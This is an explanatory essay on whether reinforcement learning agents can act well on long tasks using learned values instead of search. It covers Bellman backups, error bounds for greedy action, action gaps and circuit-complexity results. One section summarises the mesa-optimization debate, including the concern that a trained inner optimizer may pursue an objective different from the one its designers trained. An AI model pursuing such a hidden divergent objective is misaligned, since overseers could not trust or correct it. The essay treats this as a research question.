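# Learned values and skills in place of search: how far an agent can act well on long tasks without looking ahead

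## Two ways to act well on a long task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies agents, such as chess programs, robot controllers or simulated animals, that act step by step and collect rewards as they go. In a long task, the reward for a good choice can arrive many steps later, so the agent needs a way to judge an action before seeing its consequences. One way is to search, which means working through possible futures at the moment of acting and taking the action that leads to the best one. Another is to use a value function, a stored estimate, learned in training, of how much reward will follow from each situation. How far stored values can replace search is a technical question that also bears on AI safety, where many arguments concern systems that search.

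*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, illustrates both methods with a toy world, a grid of 25 cells. The agent moves one cell north, south, east or west, and loses a point if it bumps into the edge. Any action in cell A earns 10 points and moves the agent four cells down, to the bottom of the same column. Any action in cell B earns 5 points and moves it two cells down. All other moves earn nothing. The task never ends, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth.

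An agent in the cell directly below B must decide which way to go. It can collect five points at B by moving one step north. The ten points at A are three steps away, and collecting them leaves the agent further from its next reward.

An agent that searches can list sequences of actions and add up the shrunken rewards in each. If it looks two or three actions ahead, it goes north, since B is the only reward in range. At four actions it goes west, because the 10 points at A, three steps late, are worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, against 4.5 for B. At five it goes north again, because a second visit to B now fits within the five actions and brings that plan to 7.78. The choice changes twice more as the search extends to ten actions, and by then there are over a million sequences to compare. When all later rewards are counted, west is better by a small margin.

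An agent that holds the correct values does none of this work. Here they are, to one decimal place:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 22.0 | 24.4 (A) | 22.0 | 19.4 (B) | 17.5 |
| Row 2 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.8 (agent) | 16.0 |
| Row 3 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Row 4 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Row 5 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

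The agent compares the values of its four neighbours, which are 19.4 to the north, 19.8 to the west, and 16.0 to the south and east. It goes west, where the value is highest. The table of values has to be computed beforehand.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The grid is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form for such tasks. It consists of states, actions and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of acting: for each state, the probability of each action. What the agent tries to maximize is the expected return, the discounted sum of all rewards to come,

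$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 (it was 0.9 in the grid). The horizon is the number of steps over which an action's consequences matter, and the discount sets it in a soft way. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

A value function gives the return to expect. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$, the action value, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and carrying on from there. Both depend on the policy that the agent follows afterwards. The values under the best possible policy carry a star, and they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

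$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V^*(s')\,\bigr]$$

Under this equation, a state's value is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. In cell A, for example, the agent receives 10 points and lands in a cell worth 16.0, so A is worth 10 + 0.9 × 16.0 = 24.4. When the number of states is finite and $\gamma$ is below 1, exactly one function satisfies the equation in every state. Many learning methods find this function, or approximate it, by repeatedly applying the Bellman backup, which resets a state's value to the right-hand side of the equation. Each backup carries information about a reward one step further from its source.

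The greedy action is the one with the highest value, chosen without examining later steps. Here it is optimal over the whole future, because $V^*$ of the next state already includes everything that comes after it. Computer scientists normally use "greedy" for shortsighted procedures, which in general do go wrong. An agent that has only $V$ must still know where each action leads, so it searches one step ahead. An agent that has $Q$ can skip that search and pick the action with the largest value. Sutton and Barto describe $Q^*$ as a cache of all the one-step searches.

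Exact values can rarely be computed. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that the fastest computers of 2018 would have needed thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation. Practical agents therefore approximate the values, usually with a neural network that has far fewer parameters than the task has states. Correcting the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for many others, which lets the network generalize but also lets errors spread.

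### Looking ahead when the agent must act

The grid search failed because it counted nothing beyond its window. Heuristic search, the classical fix, estimates the value of the last state in each sequence and works backwards to the present choice. With the table's exact values, a search of any depth sends the agent west. Greedy choice is the same method with a depth of one, and most actual systems fall somewhere between pure search and pure values. Deeper search helps when the model of the world is right and the values are rough. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon combined learned values with a few steps of lookahead, and Tesauro found that deeper search improved the moves but took longer.

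Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS, or just tree search) is the lookahead method used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program with a similar design. It grows a tree of continuations from the current position by repeating four steps. The program follows the tree downwards, mostly along moves that have scored well so far, but sometimes along moves it has hardly tried (selection). It adds a new position at the edge of the tree (expansion). In the basic version, it then plays on from there to the end of the game with a quick, simple policy (simulation). Finally, it uses the result to update the average score of every move on the path (backup). When time runs out, the program plays a move with a strong record, often the one it visited most. AlphaZero-style programs replace the quick playout with a learned value. *On the Role of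 Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes this for MuZero, a successor that also learns its own model of the game. One output of MuZero's network estimates the value of each new position, and another, the policy, suggests which moves to try first.

An agent can also choose a whole skill instead of one move at a time. A skill treated as a single choice is called an option. It consists of a policy, a rule for where the policy may start, and a rule for when it stops. With an option for walking to A, the agent below B would choose three moves in one decision.

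### Planning for this move, planning during training

"Planning" covers two activities. In decision-time planning, the agent reaches a state and then computes one action for it. In background planning, the agent uses a model of the world to improve its policy or value function in advance, for many states at once. When it has to act, it only looks up an action using what it has already learned. Dyna, the textbook example of background planning, generates simulated experience from a model and learns from it much as it learns from real experience. Sutton and Barto recommend decision-time planning where slow responses are acceptable, as in chess, and background planning where the agent must react fast.

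Neither background planning nor decision-time planning is always better. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares them in tasks that call for fast responses. Background planning did better in the classical versions of the methods. In the modern versions, decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent learned its model as it went and when it had to transfer to a changed task.

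A single program can do both, which causes confusion. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero as a decision-time planner, and it does choose its moves that way. But Hamrick and colleagues point out that MuZero's search results also serve as training targets, so the policy network learns to predict what the tree search would have chosen. If the search is switched off at play time, "it plays without search" describes only how the program chooses its moves, because search still shaped the network during training.

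Researchers also differ on what counts as decision-time planning. The usual definition in reinforcement learning requires the agent to query an explicit model of the world. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that requirement, so a network with no built-in model can count as planning if it has learned to weigh future actions inside its own layers.

### The dispute over long tasks

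In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that searches internally. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained system that does this is a mesa-optimizer. The safety concern is that its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

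Their argument starts from a budget. Performing well takes some minimum amount of selection among possible policies, which they measure in bits, one bit for each halving of the possibilities. Training can do the selecting, or the trained system can do it on the spot. Suppose the environment comes in $N$ versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, and building a system able to do $x$ bits of its own selection costs $f(x)$ of them. The rest has to stretch over all $N$ versions, while the system's own search works entirely on the version in front of it. Each version therefore receives

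$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and one more bit of internal search is worth buying as long as it costs fewer than $N$ bits of training. With many versions, search wins. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They add an argument from compression: a recipe for solving mazes takes less space to write down than the list of turns through one long maze, so a training process that favours compact programs might find the recipe.

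They argued that tic-tac-toe needs no search because following simple rules is enough to play it perfectly. For chess, by contrast, they conjectured that a deep Q-network, which learns action values and picks the action with the highest value, would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play well, given reasonable limits on computation.

Hubinger and colleagues name diversity and branching as the drivers; task length does not appear in the formula, but other arguments bring it in. In *dxu's shortform*, a thread of notes on the forum LessWrong, dxu argues that as the path to an outcome grows longer, the possible paths multiply until rules of thumb about the path stop working, and it becomes simpler to specify the outcome and reason back to the actions. dxu allows an exception where such reasoning takes too much computation, but does not say where the crossover lies. *Ability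 to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an essay from the same forum, argues that success on long tasks in a surprising world requires an agent that keeps turning back towards its target whenever something knocks it off course. The essay explicitly limits this claim to behaviour and makes none about internal states. An agent that acts greedily on good values can also fit the description. For example, if the agent below B is pushed one cell south or east, the values in the table still lead it to A.

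A task's length alone gives no reason to search, because values summarize delayed consequences and skills shorten the task. In the grid, each extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of action sequences by four, but the value table stays at 25 numbers however far away the reward is. The possible paths do multiply, as dxu argues, but a Bellman backup doesn't have to enumerate them. Task diversity is a stronger argument for search, because if A and B move to other cells, the table is wrong, while a searcher with the new map can start at once.

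*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a reply to the compression argument, argues that search takes up computation a network could use for a better policy. Training a modern network adjusts a computation with a fixed number of serial steps and a fixed amount of memory, so whatever the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for anything else. Gradient descent, the standard training method, has too little preference for short programs to make up for this loss. The essay concedes that search may still do better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomized mazes. Part of the disagreement in the discussion beneath the essay is about what "search" means. The essay uses it to mean a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, another participant in the debate, uses it to mean any general method that accepts a problem from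 a broad class and returns a solution, which excludes a value table built for one reward.

Whether greedy choice on learned values can work on long tasks, where it fails, and where the optimization happens are separate questions. Proofs show that greedy choice works when the values are exact, and they limit the harm from small errors. Game programs with the search switched off give a practical test. The approach is likely to fail when the value function is too complicated for any network of reasonable size, when errors build up because value estimates train on other value estimates, or when goals change after training. The optimization may have moved into training, which is known as amortized optimization, or the network may have learned to search internally. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so under their definition these two cases can be told apart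 only by looking inside the network.

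## Proofs about greedy action when values are exact or slightly wrong

An agent that holds exact optimal values can act greedily and lose nothing, however long the task. Take any task with bounded rewards and a discount below 1, and let $\pi$ be the policy that takes the greedy action on $V^*$ in every state. That action attains the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation, so

$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R_1 + \gamma V^*(S_1)\bigr]$$

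where $S_1$ is the next state. The same equation holds at $S_1$, at the state after that, and so on. Substituting it into itself until it covers $n$ steps gives

$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} R_n\bigr] + \gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[V^*(S_n)\bigr]$$

As $n$ grows, the last term goes to zero and the rest converges to the expected return of $\pi$. So the greedy policy's expected return from every state $s$ is $V^*(s)$, the highest any policy can achieve. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) state this result and its converse, that every optimal policy is greedy on $V^*$, in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*.

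The guarantee covers only the return that the values measure. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a task in which an agent has 12 steps to collect a large object and a small one. An agent that acts greedily on exact values with a high discount factor goes to the large object first and runs out of time before it reaches the small one, because those values are correct only for a task without a deadline. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, avoids this mismatch by including the number of steps left in the state.

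### A corridor, sweep by sweep

Value iteration computes $V^*$ by applying the Bellman backup to every state, over and over. Consider a corridor of six cells in which the agent can step left or right. A step right from cell 6 earns 1 point and ends the task, every other step earns nothing, and a step left from cell 1 leaves the agent in place. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and all values starting at zero, the sweeps go like this:

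| Sweeps done | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Greedy action goes right in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cell 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | cells 5–6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | cells 4–6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | cells 3–6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | cells 2–6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | all cells |
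| 6 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | all cells |

In the remaining cells, left and right tie at zero. An agent that has no values but tries every sequence of $k+1$ steps behaves the same as a greedy agent after $k$ sweeps. For example, the reward is three steps from cell 4, so a search finds it at depth three and greedy choice does after two sweeps.

In any task, after $k$ sweeps from zero, a state's value is the best discounted total that an agent can collect from there in $k$ steps. This is true at $k=0$ because an agent collects nothing in zero steps, and each backup extends the total by one step. Choosing greedily on these values adds the step the agent is about to take, so the agent picks the first action of the best plan of $k+1$ steps.

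Value iteration therefore also looks ahead, but it does so in advance and for all cells at once, with far less computation. From the far end of a 20-cell corridor, an exhaustive search must compare 2²⁰ sequences of steps, a little over a million. Value iteration needs 19 sweeps to determine the greedy action in every cell, which take 19 × 20 × 2 = 760 one-step calculations.

### Values that are slightly wrong

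Now let the agent act greedily on estimates $\tilde V$ that may be wrong by up to $e$ in every state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much return it can lose. Look at the state where the agent loses most, and call that loss $L$. Let $a$ be the optimal action there and $b$ the greedy one. The agent takes $b$ because $b$ looks at least as good as $a$ on the estimates. Those estimates can be too high by $e$ in the states that follow $b$ and too low by $e$ in the states that follow $a$. The discount scales both errors, so $b$ is really worse than $a$ by at most $2\gamma e$. From the next state onwards the agent may go on making mistakes, but it can lose at most $L$ there, discounted by one step. So $L \le 2\gamma e + \gamma L$, which rearranges to

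$$L \le \frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound for greedy choice on learned action values is $2e/(1-\gamma)$. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the proof to agents that weigh the risk of an action as well as its average result.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.01$, the agent loses at most 0.18, and it can lose that much. Suppose an agent in a room can leave with reward 0 or stay with reward −0.018 per step, and all rewards outside are 0. Leaving is optimal, and the true value is 0 both inside and outside. If the estimate is 0.01 too high inside and 0.01 too low outside, the two actions tie at −0.009. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way stays forever, and its discounted rewards add up to −0.18. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the agent repeats a small mistake at every step.

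The bound loosens quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the worst-case loss at 198% for a value error of 1%, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.99$, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". But in a task whose only reward is a single point at the goal, no policy can lose more than 1 point, so a bound of 1.98 doesn't rule out any possible loss.

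An agent can also fail completely and still have a small loss, as Singh and Yee warn. If the goal is worth 1, lies 50 steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value at the start is about 0.005. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore loses only about 0.005, which is well within the bound.

### What lookahead adds when the model is right

Suppose the agent searches $h$ steps ahead and uses $\tilde V$ to judge the states where the search stops. As Efroni and colleagues point out, this is the same as making $h-1$ sweeps of value iteration from $\tilde V$ and then choosing greedily. The gain comes from a property of the Bellman backup, known as contraction. If two sets of values differ by at most $e$, they differ by at most $\gamma e$ after a backup, because next values enter with weight $\gamma$ and taking the best action cannot widen the difference. A backup leaves $V^*$ unchanged, so $h-1$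 sweeps bring $\tilde V$ to within $\gamma^{h-1}e$ of it. Putting this smaller error into Singh and Yee's bound gives

$$L \le \frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound falls from 0.18 with one step of lookahead to about 0.07 with ten. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten steps lower it only from 1.98 to 1.81, and halving it takes about 69 steps beyond the first. Lookahead of a fixed depth therefore reduces the bound by a smaller fraction in tasks where distant rewards matter more.

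Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that choosing an action by one-step lookahead amounts to a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. Newton's method squares small errors instead of just shrinking them. For example, suppose an agent at position $x$ moves by $u$ and incurs a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ at each step, with no discount. The lowest possible total cost is $1.618x^2$. If the agent estimates this cost as $2x^2$, which is 24% too high, its greedy move takes it two thirds of the way to zero, and its actual total cost is $1.625x^2$, only 0.4% above the minimum.

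Deeper lookahead improves the starting point of the Newton step. In a finite task with $\gamma$ below 1, a deep enough search with a correct model always finds an optimal action, however inaccurate the values are. Because there are finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest difference in value between an optimal action and a worse one. By the contraction argument, the agent cannot pick a worse action once $2\gamma^h e$ is below that difference.

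Bertsekas concludes that how well a system acts depends mostly on search at play time and only secondarily on training. He cites AlphaZero, whose trained policy plays much worse without search. The Newton argument supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because the step that turned a 24% error into a 0.4% loss was a greedy choice using a one-step model. That step also needed values that were already roughly right, which training provides.

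### What lookahead adds when the model is wrong

A search also relies on predictions of where actions lead, and errors in these build up along the plan. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derived a bound for an agent whose model and values are both imperfect. Let the model misplace at most a share $m$ of the probability of the next state. After $t$ steps, its forecast of where the agent will be can be off by up to $tm$. If the search itself finds the best plan under the model, the loss is at most

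$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^h}\Bigl[\,m R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} t\gamma^t + m h\gamma^h V_{\max} + \gamma^h e\Bigr]$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value. For simplicity, the proof has the agent carry out all $h$ steps of a plan before it plans again. It then consults its values only once every $h$ steps, so with a perfect model the formula gives less than the earlier $2\gamma^h e/(1-\gamma)$.

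Take a task with a single reward of 1, so that both maxima are 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $e = 0.01$ and a model that misplaces one part in a thousand. The formula then gives these limits:

| Steps of lookahead | Part due to the values | Part due to the model | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.018 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
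| 50 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Five steps is the best depth here, and deeper searches rely more on a model that is slightly wrong. The best depth would be smaller with a less accurate model and larger with less accurate values. Sikchi and colleagues expect lookahead to help when data are scarce, because the value function then tends to be less accurate than the model.

An agent that looks one step ahead can still act poorly. In Kolomeytsev's analysis, the agent predicts a single next state for each action and uses that state's value as the action's score. When outcomes are random, this score can differ from the average value over all possible next states, even if both the prediction and the values are good. Kolomeytsev constructs a case in which errors in these scores keep the policy's loss above a fixed level. An agent with learned action values avoids this source of error because it needs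 no model when it acts.

### Errors that enter during training

Singh and Yee's $e$ is the distance between the finished values and $V^*$, which no training method controls directly. What a method can limit is the error of each update. Suppose every sweep of value iteration adds a fresh error of up to $\varepsilon$. Each sweep also shrinks the old errors by $\gamma$, so the total can build up to $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The limit on the loss becomes

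$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The same limit applies to approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the current policy's values and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

*Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) proves that no better general limit exists for these algorithms. Its example is a row of states with two actions: stepping left, which gives zero reward, and staying in place, which gives a negative reward. The errors move one state along the row in each round, always in the most harmful direction. Eventually the greedy policy chooses to stay in one state and receives the negative reward at every step from then on.

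Improving on this takes a different algorithm or further assumptions. Lesner and Scherrer propose keeping the last $\ell$ policies and cycling through them, newest first. In the example, the policy with the mistake acts only once every $\ell$ steps. The limit becomes $2\gamma\varepsilon/\bigl((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^\ell)\bigr)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 stored policies, it drops from 198 to about 3. Kolomeytsev shows that if the task lasts at most $H$ steps and the state includes a clock, only errors from the latest $H-1$ rounds of training affect the bound.

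Lookahead during training can also help, provided the algorithm reuses what the search computed. Efroni and colleagues study a method that picks its policy by searching $h$ steps ahead but updates its values from the old estimates. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a two-step search and one-step updates, the error can grow by 71% in a round. If the method instead updates from the values the search just computed for the next states, the error shrinks by 19%, given suitable starting values.

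All these limits depend on the largest error in any state, whereas networks are trained to reduce an average error over the states in their data. Lesner and Scherrer give a version for average errors, but it has an extra factor that grows with the mismatch between the training states and the states that some policy might reach. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy (2005) found a benefit in weighting the errors by how often the resulting policy visits each state.

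We can therefore conclude little about a particular trained network from the bounds. They do show that small errors everywhere cannot cause an unlimited loss, and that a long task does not by itself make greedy choice fail. But nobody can measure $e$ without knowing $V^*$. Singh and Yee instead limit $e$ to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the largest change in any state's value after one more Bellman backup. Finding $\delta$ requires checking every state, which nobody could do in a game the size of backgammon. A large bound doesn't predict failure either, since the examples that reach it need errors exactly where they do the most damage. Experiments are needed to find out how errors grow in trained networks.

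### The action gap

A value error does no harm unless it changes the agent's choice. The action gap of a state is the difference in true value between its best and second-best actions. If every action value is wrong by less than half the gap, a greedy agent still chooses the best action. In the grid of the previous section, the agent below B gains about 0.32 by going west instead of north, so it still chooses correctly if its errors are below about 0.16, which is about 1% of the values it compares.

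Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to explain why agents often act almost perfectly on poor value estimates. When the gap is large, value errors are less likely to change the choice, and when it is tiny, the wrong action loses little value. The rarer small gaps are, the faster the loss falls as the values improve. In a random walk along a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$, the value error after $k$ sweeps shrank like $\gamma^k$ and the loss like $\gamma^{1.85k}$, which is nearly the square of the error's rate. Farahmand's proof covers tasks with two actions. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) reaches a similar result: a single choice loses at most twice the value error, and it loses value only where the gap is small.

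*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) places the loss from greedy action in states where the gap in value between the best action and another is about as large as the estimation error, and neither is small. It adds that if errors spread from state to state during training, a whole region can look better than it is, and the agent can then choose even an action that is much worse than the best one.

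Long tasks with one distant reward have very small gaps. Let a goal be worth 1, with the reward delayed by $T$ steps, so that the agent's present state is worth $\gamma^T$. A step in the right direction keeps that value, while a step the wrong way delays the reward by two more steps and leaves $\gamma^{T+2}$. The gap is

$$\gamma^T(1-\gamma^2)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gap is about 0.0073 at $T = 100$ and 0.00013 at $T = 500$. Greedy choice on learned action values is safe only if their errors stay below half the gap, which is 0.0036 at $T = 100$ and 0.000065 at $T = 500$. An error of 0.01 is too large even beside the goal, where the gap is just under 0.02.

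Choosing a better $\gamma$ widens the gap, but only to a limited extent. For a given distance $T$, the gap is widest when $\gamma^2 = T/(T+2)$, which makes $\gamma$ almost exactly 0.99 at $T = 100$ and 0.998 at $T = 500$. At $T = 500$, this choice widens the gap from 0.00013 to about 0.0015. With $\gamma$ tuned to $T$, the gap shrinks roughly as $0.74/T$ instead of exponentially. However, one value function must cover states at every distance, so no single $\gamma$ suits them all.

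*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) modifies the Bellman backup to widen the gaps directly without changing the optimal policy, and reports much better performance. Van Seijen and colleagues doubt that small gaps alone are the problem. They trained agents on a 50-state chain with approximate values, and performance collapsed at low discount factors. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times larger but didn't help, which is not surprising because larger rewards also mean larger errors. They blame uneven gaps, since with a low discount factor the gaps near the goal are many times larger than those far from it. An approximator that shares parameters between states can then make errors that are trivial near the goal but larger than the gaps far away.

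### Predicting steps instead of values

An agent can avoid exponential shrinkage by predicting how many steps remain and choosing the action with the lowest count. The counts for a step the right way and a step the wrong way then differ by two at any distance, so errors of less than one step are safe. Van Seijen and colleagues do something close to this by learning the logarithm of the action values. The logarithm of $\gamma^T$ is $T\ln\gamma$, which is proportional to the number of steps. With this change, their agents performed much better at low discount factors.

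The precision required is still high. At a distance of 500 steps, keeping the error below one step requires accuracy to within 0.2%, and doubling the distance halves the allowed percentage error. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so Van Seijen and colleagues add a small constant $\gamma^k$ to each value before taking the logarithm. This blurs differences between goals more than about $k$ steps away.

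Randomness is also a problem, because averaging steps can rank actions differently from averaging values. Suppose one action reaches the goal in either 10 or 1,000 steps, with equal probability, and another always takes 200. The first averages 505 steps, so an agent that minimizes average steps chooses the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the first is worth 0.45 and the second 0.13. Van Seijen and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging random outcomes on the ordinary scale before taking logarithms, and they prove that their method converges to the correct values. Their proof covers a table with an entry for every state and action, but long tasks usually need a network, and for some tasks no compact network can represent the values.

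## Proofs that some tasks have no compact value function

The error bounds above assume a value function close to the true one, but a network may be too small to represent one. If $n$ yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are $2^n$ states, each with its own value. The representation complexity of a function is the size of the smallest circuit or network that computes it. For a decision task, theorists compare the complexity of the rules (where each action leads and what reward it brings), the best policy and the optimal values. Even when the rules are simple, the optimal values can be very hard to represent.

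The standard measure uses Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps it must do one after another. "Compact" means polynomial size: the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The class AC0 contains the functions that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can compute when each gate may take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

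*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) begins with a task on a row of $n$ bits. At each step the agent picks two bits to flip, and it earns a point whenever all the bits are 0. The rules are in AC0, because each new bit depends only on the old bit and on whether the agent chose to flip it. A state has a positive value exactly when its number of 1s is even, since flipping two bits never turns an odd count into an even one. A circuit for the values would therefore also compute parity, which a 1984 theorem shows is not in AC0.

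This proof needs no unproved assumption, but it has little bearing on neural networks, which can count the 1s in a few layers. Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broader family of tasks built on the majority function. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) object that this function is in TC0, so a network with a fixed number of layers can represent those values too.

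### The 3-SAT decision process

Feng and Zhong build a harder task from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause consists of three alternatives joined by "or", such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". 3-SAT is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in NP.

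A state of the task consists of a formula with $n$ clauses, a setting of $n$ variables and a step counter. An episode goes like this:

1. The agent sees the formula and chooses to try or to give up. Giving up earns 0.5 at the end, whatever the agent does afterwards.
2. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time. Its $k$th choice makes variable $k$ true or false.
3. After the last variable, it earns 1 if the formula is true and nothing otherwise.

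The rules can be computed in AC0. To compute the reward, a circuit looks up each variable's setting, takes an OR within each clause, and then takes an AND over all the clauses. Longer formulas make these layers wider but don't add new ones. Computing the moves is even simpler, because each action changes one variable and the counter.

At the first step, trying is worth 1 if the formula can be made true and 0 if it cannot, while giving up is worth 0.5. So the agent should try exactly when the formula can be made true. Any circuit that computes the best first action, or the value of trying, also solves 3-SAT. Feng and Zhong show that both problems are in NP, which makes them NP-complete.

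Approximating the values doesn't help, because the value of trying is either 0 or 1, and an estimate with an error below 0.5 still shows whether the formula has a solution. The proof that greedy choice is optimal on exact values still holds here. An agent that had those values could find a solution without search by setting each variable to whichever option kept the value at 1, but the difficulty is in storing the function.

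How hard the value is to compute depends on the number of remaining steps, as Feng and Zhong point out. At the last step the value is the reward, which is easy to compute. With ten variables still unset, a circuit can check all 1,024 ways to set them. In the grid of the first section, moving the reward farther away left the value table at 25 numbers, but here each additional step adds a variable and doubles the number of settings.

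The same construction works for any NP-complete problem. The state then holds the memory of a machine that may branch at each step, and the agent's actions choose the branches.

### Easy policy, hard values

In another of Feng and Zhong's tasks, the agent receives a Boolean circuit with $n$ gates and evaluates one gate per step. The reward is 1 if the final gate outputs 1. The policy is simple enough for an AC0 circuit to compute, since the agent can pick any unevaluated gate whose inputs it already knows. But the value of the starting state depends on the final gate's output, and computing that is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Theorists believe that parallel machines of polynomial size, including shallow networks, cannot solve such problems in only a few steps.

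An agent can therefore act perfectly here with a compact policy network, even though no shallow network could predict how much reward it will collect. When the number of actions is polynomial, a compact network for action values always gives a compact policy network too, because finding the best action takes only a few more layers to compare the values.

Feng and Zhong conclude that rules tend to be easiest to represent, then policies, then values. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a task with complicated dynamics and no rewards, but call them pathological. This seems to dismiss the exceptions too readily, because much of what a robot's camera records has no effect on its reward, and a full model of the scene would have to predict all of it.

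### A fractal value function

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) shows a similar gap in a task whose state is a number between 0 and 1. Both actions double the number and drop the whole part, which shifts every binary digit one place to the left. One action also adds $2^{-H}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the binary point is 1, and takes a small penalty each time it adds $2^{-H}$.

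With $\gamma = 0.9$, $H$ is 10. Adding changes the tenth digit of the next state, which was the eleventh digit of the current state. If that digit was 0, it becomes 1 and reaches the front ten steps later, where it is worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The fee is about 0.08, so adding is worthwhile. If the digit was already 1, the resulting carry gains less than the fee. The best policy is to add exactly when the eleventh digit is 0.

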